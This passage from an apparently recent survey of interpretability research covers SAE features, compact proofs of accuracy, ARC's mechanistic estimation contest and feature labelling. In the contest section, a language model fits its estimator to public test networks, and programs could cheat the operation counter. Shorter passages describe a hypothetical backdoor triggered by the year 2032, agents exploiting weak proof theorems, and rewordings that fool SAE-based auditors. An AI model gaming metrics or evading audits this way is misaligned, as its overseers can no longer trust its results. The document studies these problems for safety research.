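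The third concerns whether SAE features are real or accidents of training. In his audit, Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE with another seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that as SAEs get larger, they recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. They tested SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers. As they predicted, many features of small SAEs reappeared in all the larger ones. Both findings could be true if common features recur and rare ones don't.

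SAE features can also work better than the original activations on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared the two at matching corresponding statements in different formal languages. SAE features raised the score by 0.30 when matching the proof language Lean 4 to HOL Light, but by only 0.03 when matching Lean 4 to Isabelle. They made little difference on most programming languages and did worse on C++.

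Anthropic still publishes new kinds of SAE, but its priorities have also changed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components, towards work that could help safety within 18 months. One of its newer tools replaces an SAE's list of features with a written description of the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

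The most direct challenge comes from Cammarata at the company Goodfire, who now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in that early image model. He blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, researchers could often study a model's neurons without training an SAE first.

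## Proving what a model does from its mechanism

The scores described so far come from running a network on a sample of inputs, so they can miss failures on other inputs. A proof can cover every input. The simplest proof that a network is right 99% of the time is a record of running it on every possible input, which is feasible only for toy networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced shorter proofs, called compact proofs, which use knowledge of the network's mechanism to avoid trying every input.

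A compact proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy}(M)\quad\text{for every network } M \text{ of the given design.}$$

The theorem needs to be proved only once. Running the program on a particular trained network then gives a lower bound, or guaranteed minimum, on that network's accuracy. A program that always outputs 0 satisfies the theorem but is useless, while one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but may take far too long. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the theorem is short by comparison.

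### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

At the last position, the head attends mostly to the largest number, because raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. The head then raises the logit of the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, nor does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

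The network has $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Trying them all takes roughly $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations and requires no understanding of the network.

The next proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate contributions. Take the input 12, 40, 7, 23. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 40 and the final 23 together add 10 to the lead of the right answer over some wrong one, while the 12 takes away 3 and the 7 takes away 4. The lead is then 3. If both of the other numbers were 12, the lead would be 4, and if both were 7, it would be 2. The real input's lead is the average of these two, so if the network gets both simpler inputs right, it must get the real one right too. (The head also rescales its attention weights to add up to 1, but this can't change which answer is ahead.)

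The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of the third number. Because order hardly matters, the program can assume the least favourable order without weakening the guarantee much. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because when one case fails, the proof cannot count any input that depends on it as correct, including inputs that the network gets right.

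To run in less than cubic time, the program has to avoid trying every possible third number. This is possible because the head attends to larger numbers. A number well below the largest gets almost no attention, so the program can assume the worst case for all such numbers at once. Copying simplifies the other half of the check. For each of the 64 possible largest numbers, the program confirms that copying it raises the right logit enough to outweigh the direct path's worst-case effect. This takes about $2^{21}$ operations, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

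Much of the loss comes from choosing the worst case separately for quantities that depend on each other. Suppose $f$ is 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, while $g$ is within 1 of 10 when $y=1$ and within 1 of 0 when $y=2$. Their sum is always at least 9, but a program that minimises $f$ and $g$ separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses a different $y$ for each. Gross and colleagues recover most of this loss by splitting $g$ into its average for each $y$ and a small remainder. The program adds the average to $f$ before minimising, which gives 10, then subtracts 1 for the remainder to get 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

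| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Separate paths; order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also: the head attends to larger numbers and copies them | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | Also: one "size" pattern explains nearly all the attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

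The last proof doesn't save any operations overall, because the program still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to bound that part with fewer operations. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions.

The reduction in computation is much larger for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees an average of 88.4% in under two minutes.

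### Why a false explanation gives a weak bound

A circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on which ablation researchers choose. A proof doesn't require that choice, because the program must use whatever values would hurt the network's performance most for everything unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

This also protects against wrong explanations. The program can use an explanation to decide what to approximate, but it has to calculate the possible error from the real weights. If someone wrongly claimed that the head attended to smaller numbers, the approximation would be far from the real attention scores, so the possible error would be large and the bound would drop towards zero. A program that trusted the claim without calculating the error might output a bound higher than the true accuracy, so it wouldn't satisfy the theorem.

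The tightness of a bound can therefore measure how well an explanation fits. The simplified-attention proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for the attention scores. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for those of the 151 networks that fit this assumption more closely. The strongest such relationship explained 41% of the variation in tightness.

### How small errors add up

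Pessimal ablation becomes a problem in larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which moves a logit up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel out and the total is typically around 10. But unless someone can show why they cancel out, a proven bound has to allow for a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny networks, where the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the final product leaves little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

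They call this compounding structureless error and consider it a key obstacle to compact proofs. They also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, better explanations of the important parts wouldn't be enough. They suggest that future work could avoid this problem by estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees.

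### Using proofs to compare explanations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks receive two permutations (ways of rearranging five objects) and must identify the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

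Earlier researchers disagreed about how such networks do this. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that they represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron responds the same way to every permutation within a block called a coset. Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups noticed real properties of single neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In their explanation, the neurons track how permutations move the points of a small fixed set, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25 for this set.

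To test an explanation, their program takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the lead of its right answer over the best wrong one.
3. Use the real weights to calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

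If the margin is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be 8, the program counts the input as an error, although the network may still get it right. The points explanation implies that the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so the second step needs only one run to check all 14,400.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time. The points explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The failed proofs helped the researchers see where their explanation was incomplete. When they inspected the networks, they found 45 that didn't fit it. In some of these, for example, certain pairs of points had no neuron. The bound averaged 91.7%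 among the other 55.

But a weak bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. Someone has to turn the informal explanation into a program, and a poor translation can produce a weak bound even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset explanation is partly right and that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

A tight bound is much stronger evidence in favour of an explanation, and here proofs did better than interventions. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, and the results still favoured it.

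Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that compact proofs are a promising way to judge mechanistic explanations produced by any method. One reason is that the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. A good explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less computation. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

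### Building proofs from learned features

Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, then

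$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\text{new error in layer }\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Anyone who has a crosscoder for a network could apply this rule layer by layer.

Errors can also grow quickly under this rule. If each of 12 layers can double an error and adds only 0.01 of its own, the bound on the final error is about 41. The recipe gives useful bounds for single MLP layers in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model.

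Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. The paper describes a training penalty to reduce this, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Such penalties could make later proofs tighter, but the method still doesn't fully cover attention.

### Circuits with guarantees

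*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) takes a more automatic approach. It uses neural network verifiers, programs that calculate what a network can output across a whole region of inputs, instead of a new proof for each mechanism. For example, if $x$ is between 1 and 2, then $3x-4$ is between −1 and 2, and after ReLU it is between 0 and 2. A verifier carries such ranges through every layer, using more refined methods to keep them from becoming too wide.

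To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues connect it and the full network to the same input and ask the verifier whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen amount. Their search removes components one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, but only if the verifier can still prove that the answer is no. They offer three kinds of guarantee:

- Input: the circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a small region around the given examples.
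- Patching: it stays close whatever values the components outside it take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values.
- Size: the circuit contains nothing that the search could have left out.

The size guarantee is hard to meet because some components can be removed only together. Suppose three components output $b$, $a$ and $a$, each of which is 0 or 1, and the network combines them so that two equal values cancel out, leaving $b$. Removing either $a$ alone changes the answer, so a search that tests one component at a time keeps all three, even though both $a$'s could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that a one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also show that combining the input and patching guarantees can satisfy this condition.

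They tested the method on small image classifiers against the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. For the input guarantee, they checked how often the circuits from the sampled search held up throughout the region, as those from the proof-based search always did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held up | Average size, sampled and proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
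| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second per circuit. The patching results were similar. Circuits the search found with zeros or averages held up 33% to 63% of the time.

These guarantees are narrower than a bound on accuracy. They show that a circuit agrees with the network near certain images, but not that the network is right or that the circuit works for images outside those regions. The method also depends on verifiers, which can't yet handle the most advanced models.

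Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to parts of language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They were worried that an SAE's features could change when someone merely rewords a request. In their example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen concern dangerous cultures, but when a synonym replaces one of the words, they concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would let the reworded request through.

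For GPT-2, they calculated an upper bound on how far an SAE's reconstruction could be from the real activation within a region covering such rewordings. The bounds were large, especially in later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors in later layers, so overestimation by the verifier can't be the only reason. Retraining the SAE for layer 6 with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Part of the cause may be GPT-2's sensitivity to rewording, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its top prediction 21% of the time.

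Each guarantee covers one layer. To prove something about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every activation leaving one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. At layer 6, the region they can currently handle is about five times too small.

### What AI can automate

Writing proofs is a good task for language models because a small, trusted program can check the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that hallucinations do little harm here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

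Models can now write very long proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The researchers included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the first compact proofs.

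This is good evidence that AI can write the theorem half of a compact proof, and Ladner and Althoff have already used AI to help formalise their proofs in Lean. But proving things about trained weights differs in important ways from both of Anthropic's projects.

A proof about a program can often follow the programmer's reasons for writing the code. Nobody chose the individual weights of a network, and many may contribute only the structureless error that makes bounds useless. Software properties can also be exact. If a program can crash, someone can fix the bug and prove that the new version can't crash, whereas a network that is right 99.92% of the time has no single faulty line to fix.

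Claude also had a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, to build on. For most behaviours of a language model, nobody has an explanation to formalise. A longer proof can't make up for this by checking every input, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ inputs of only ten tokens. Gross and colleagues similarly describe the difficulties with proofs as difficulties with understanding networks.

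For small networks with a known mechanism, the search for better proofs looks like a good task for an agent. Gross and colleagues made 100 sub-cubic proofs by combining a few choices about what to approximate and how to bound the error. An agent could try many more combinations and keep whichever gave the highest lower bound on accuracy. Unlike a faithfulness score, this bound can't rise above the true accuracy, no matter how hard the agent optimises it. The search requires a computer-checked theorem that accounts for rounding errors, and a fixed limit on the number of operations. Without the limit, an agent could raise the bound just by trying more inputs, and learn nothing about the mechanism.

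### Choosing the theorem

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is the one that matters. Gross and colleagues' theorem is about average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. Their networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably than larger ones. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of these small numbers, so a network could fail on all of them and still be right 99.99% of the time. The theorem would still be true, but the network would be useless to someone who only used small numbers.

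The software proofs have similar limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to specified ways of starting the programs and inputs under 64 MB, and rely on a model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, but they could still give the wrong answer.

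An agent told to prove something could exploit the same gap. Ladner and Althoff describe an SAE that activates the same safe features for every input. One could prove that rewording an input never changes its features, but the SAE would be worthless to an auditor. They therefore also require the SAE to match the model's activations. They note that this still isn't enough, because an SAE with too few features may have none for the unsafe concept.

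Gross and colleagues' method works for any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. It is easy to specify that a model outputs the largest number, but there is no accepted formal definition of not deceiving users. People would have to agree on one before they could judge the value of a proof that a model would not deceive its users.

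## Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

A proof has to cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, estimates the typical case instead, without the guarantee a proof would give. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to deduce its average behaviour, such as its accuracy or how often it would do something catastrophic. They call the result a mechanistic estimate.

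ARC scores such an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The method to beat is random sampling, running the network on random inputs and averaging its outputs.

### Deduction and sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference with a problem about prime numbers. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion.

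Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimated average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an estimate of about 0, because the two scores are about equally common and seem unrelated from one number to the next. It then corrects only for the numbers it has checked, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

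If the scores had a pattern that the estimator didn't account for, its estimate could be badly wrong where sampling would be roughly right. ARC is betting that every such pattern has an explanation the estimator could use. The term "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

The main reason to predict a network's behaviour from its weights is that sampling takes too many samples to estimate the probability of rare events. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take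 about $10^{18}$.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers might never fake such inputs convincingly enough to trigger the change, but the weights must contain the branch that checks the year.

Predicting a real language model's behaviour from its weights is still mostly a hope. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability, sometimes as low as one in a billion, that small transformers would output certain rare tokens. They were limited to about 100,000 runs. The best methods were forms of importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. A method that used the last layer's activations beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

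### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over $N$ random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output across inputs. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that, given the weights and a suitable explanation of the network, achieves an expected squared error of at most about $\sigma^2/N$ in the computing time of $N$ runs.

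The explanation could simply contain the answer, so Neyman and colleagues require the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network, not just one. They don't require people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC hopes that a second algorithm could find the explanation by building it up while the network trains.

The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* explains why the principle might be true. Suppose a circuit should output a 1 on 50% of inputs but does so on only 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference has a cause, such as two parts of the circuit reusing the same input, an explanation can include that cause. If it is an accident that arises because only the first 10 input bits affect the output, the explanation can include that fact instead, and the estimator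 can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits. With time for only 512, it would assume 50% for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. The family ARC has studied most finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network in this family gets only two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one.

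The network reads one number at a time and keeps two hidden values:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(Ax_0),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(Bh_1+Ax_1),\qquad \text{logits}=Ch_2.$$

$A$ has two weights, $B$ four and $C$ four. ARC also built a perfect version by hand:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the hidden values are (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, one final hidden value is the second number minus the first, and the other is the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero.

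The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less even. The second logit minus the first is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, any difference between $a_0$ and $a_1$ is harmless. The other two contain the inputs where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are nearly equal, and there $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

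The error rate now follows from geometry. Plot each input as a point $(x_0,x_1)$. The network is wrong only in two thin wedges between the line $a_0x_0=a_1x_1$ and the line $x_0=x_1$. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2048}}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

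This estimate is very close to the measured rate. It took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate without anyone fully understanding the network. To measure understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising each step of the explanation is and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given that explanation. ARC measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss.

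| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Check the signs of all 10 weights and whether each weight in $B$ is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Find that the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left over | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. If only one in $2^{40}$ random sets of weights would perform as well, training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with a much higher total still relies on coincidences that a better explanation would account for. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly about right here because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so it considers the network fully understood.

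The method penalises going through cases one by one. Doing so was fine with six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure of this.

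The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what several of its 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others leave out one recent position, take the largest remaining number and subtract the latest number. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

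Many interpretability papers would end there, but ARC's researchers still couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. This is because most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that they couldn't untangle, and the approximations introduce errors that nobody has bounded or estimated. They challenged others to match sampling on this network and would consider success a major breakthrough.

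ARC's main progress since then has been on networks with random weights. In June 2026, one of its researchers wrote that they did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure to an estimator.

### Starting with random weights

ARC treats networks with random weights as the first step, because every network has random weights before training. Its method, cumulant propagation, calculates statistics of the activations in one layer from those in the layer before. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, so we can calculate that its average after ReLU is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx2.0$ without running the neuron. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent, so the method also tracks how groups of neurons vary together.

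*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, for a fixed depth and accuracy, the best version of its estimation method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed to reach the same error. It also did well on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30% in the computing time of $N$ samples. The method performs worse on deeper networks.

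### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd made this problem a public contest with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The contest had three rounds, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give their sizes and budgets.

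| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72\times10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |

Each budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The reference answers in Phase 1 used about 15,000 times as much sampling. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with that share counted as no lower than a set minimum, and lower scores are better.

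The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* let entrants use language models as much as they liked and didn't require them to understand the resulting code. ARC ran the contest partly to learn how far language models could get by hill-climbing on a clear metric. ARC also warned that programs could get around the tool that counts operations, for example by changing numbers held in memory. Phase 2 banned all computation outside that tool, with automated checks on every submission and a person to review unresolved cases.

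AIcrowd closed Phase 2 on 17 October 2026. It was due to name the winners on 15 November but doesn't appear to have published a final ranking by early December, so the available scores come from public leaderboards and entrants' write-ups.

In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used one fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs for every network and scored $1.55\times10^{-7}$, about four times better than plain sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* described a mechanistic entry that scored about $1.65\times10^{-6}$, ten times worse. AIcrowd then made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. That seems to have helped. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) described a cumulant-propagation method that was around tenth on the Phase 2 leaderboard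 and used only a quarter of the budget.

There is less evidence about what AI contributed, because most entrants published nothing. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864, nearly all undocumented, that scored better than the entrant's own.

Another entrant left almost all the research, including the ideas and experiments, to language models. When the score suddenly improved during the warm-up, a second model checked the work and found that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. The entrant then banned this. The project ended with a list of 69 rejected ideas, but a bug in the code that summarised the experiments had reversed at least one verdict.

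### Why the task suits an agent

This is one of the easiest interpretability tasks to score. A program can generate as many new networks as required, and extra sampling provides the reference answers, so nobody has to label anything. The agent doesn't need access to a valuable model, and it produces a narrow program that only does arithmetic.

AIcrowd planned to rank each team's chosen program on new networks generated from a private seed, so a team wouldn't gain by overfitting to the public networks or by keeping changes that raised its score only by chance. Cheating the operation counter is a more serious problem, because a program that does it could still score well on new networks.

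### What the score leaves out

A program can win without explaining anything. skye_nygaard's inputs are the same for every network, so choosing them requires no understanding of any particular one. The Alignment Research Center therefore offers separate, discretionary prizes for algorithmic ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) express less interest in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. Entrants must disclose how they used language models and label as guesswork any explanation they haven't validated. In the discussion under *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, an organiser asked for more of a "human touch" in write-ups so that reviewers could follow them more easily.

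ARC had hoped to replace some of this judgement with a formal test. The squared errors of sampling with 1, 2, 3 and more runs add up to $\sigma^2(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots)$, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property, without anyone having to define "mechanistic".

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. They verified it in Lean. The matching sampling principle survives, but the formal test doesn't work in general. The test was also too easy to pass, because methods that merely spread their inputs evenly often have a finite total too. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues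 now call this a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have moved more of their effort to conceptual work and to preparing for more capable AI systems.

Success on random networks may also not carry over to trained ones. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training wouldn't help predict its behaviour. ARC proposes recording the network's structure as it forms during training, but doesn't yet know how to do so.

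Another difficulty is that a deployed model receives questions from people rather than the random noise used in the contest, and nobody can deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling because, although training may have optimised the model to look safe, nothing has optimised the world to look safe.

Researchers also lack an objective score for the events that matter most. In the experiments on small language models, Hilton's team could check probabilities as low as one in a billion by running each model a billion times. Nobody can check an estimate of $10^{-18}$ this way, so researchers would have to trust a method because it had worked on more common events.

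## Naming features in human concepts

A feature's name has to make sense to people, whereas a mechanistic estimate can be accurate even if nobody can read the explanation behind it. An SAE produces a numbered list of directions, so before researchers can use feature 18,713, they need to know that it is active on text about filing taxes. One dictionary can hold 131,072 features, too many to name by hand, so language models write most of the names, or labels.

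### From example texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and record where each feature is active. They used 10 million tokens.
2. Pick 40 short excerpts that activate the feature and mark the active tokens.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
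4. Give the description to a language model that can't see the activations, and score how well it predicts them on other excerpts.

There are three common scores. Suppose the label is "names of months" and the excerpt is "The rent is due in March".

- Simulation: the scoring model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature. It should give "March" a high number and everything else zero. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.
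- Detection: the scoring model decides whether the excerpt as a whole activates the feature. Here it should answer yes.
- Fuzzing: the scoring model sees the excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. It should accept a mark on "March" and reject one on "rent".

Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Even with the cheaper methods, scoring labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels cost about $200 to write and nearly $6,000 to score by detection.

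A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ. One label, for verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The fuzzing score was high because the scoring model matched a marked "is" to the label. The detection score was low because the label didn't specify which sentences with such verbs activate the feature.

### Too narrow and too broad

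One of Paulo and colleagues' features is active on "buffer" and similar words for separation, but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A labeller given only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly produced a label that was too narrow, describing a buffer as something that separates or protects. A labeller given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths included the other words in its label, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

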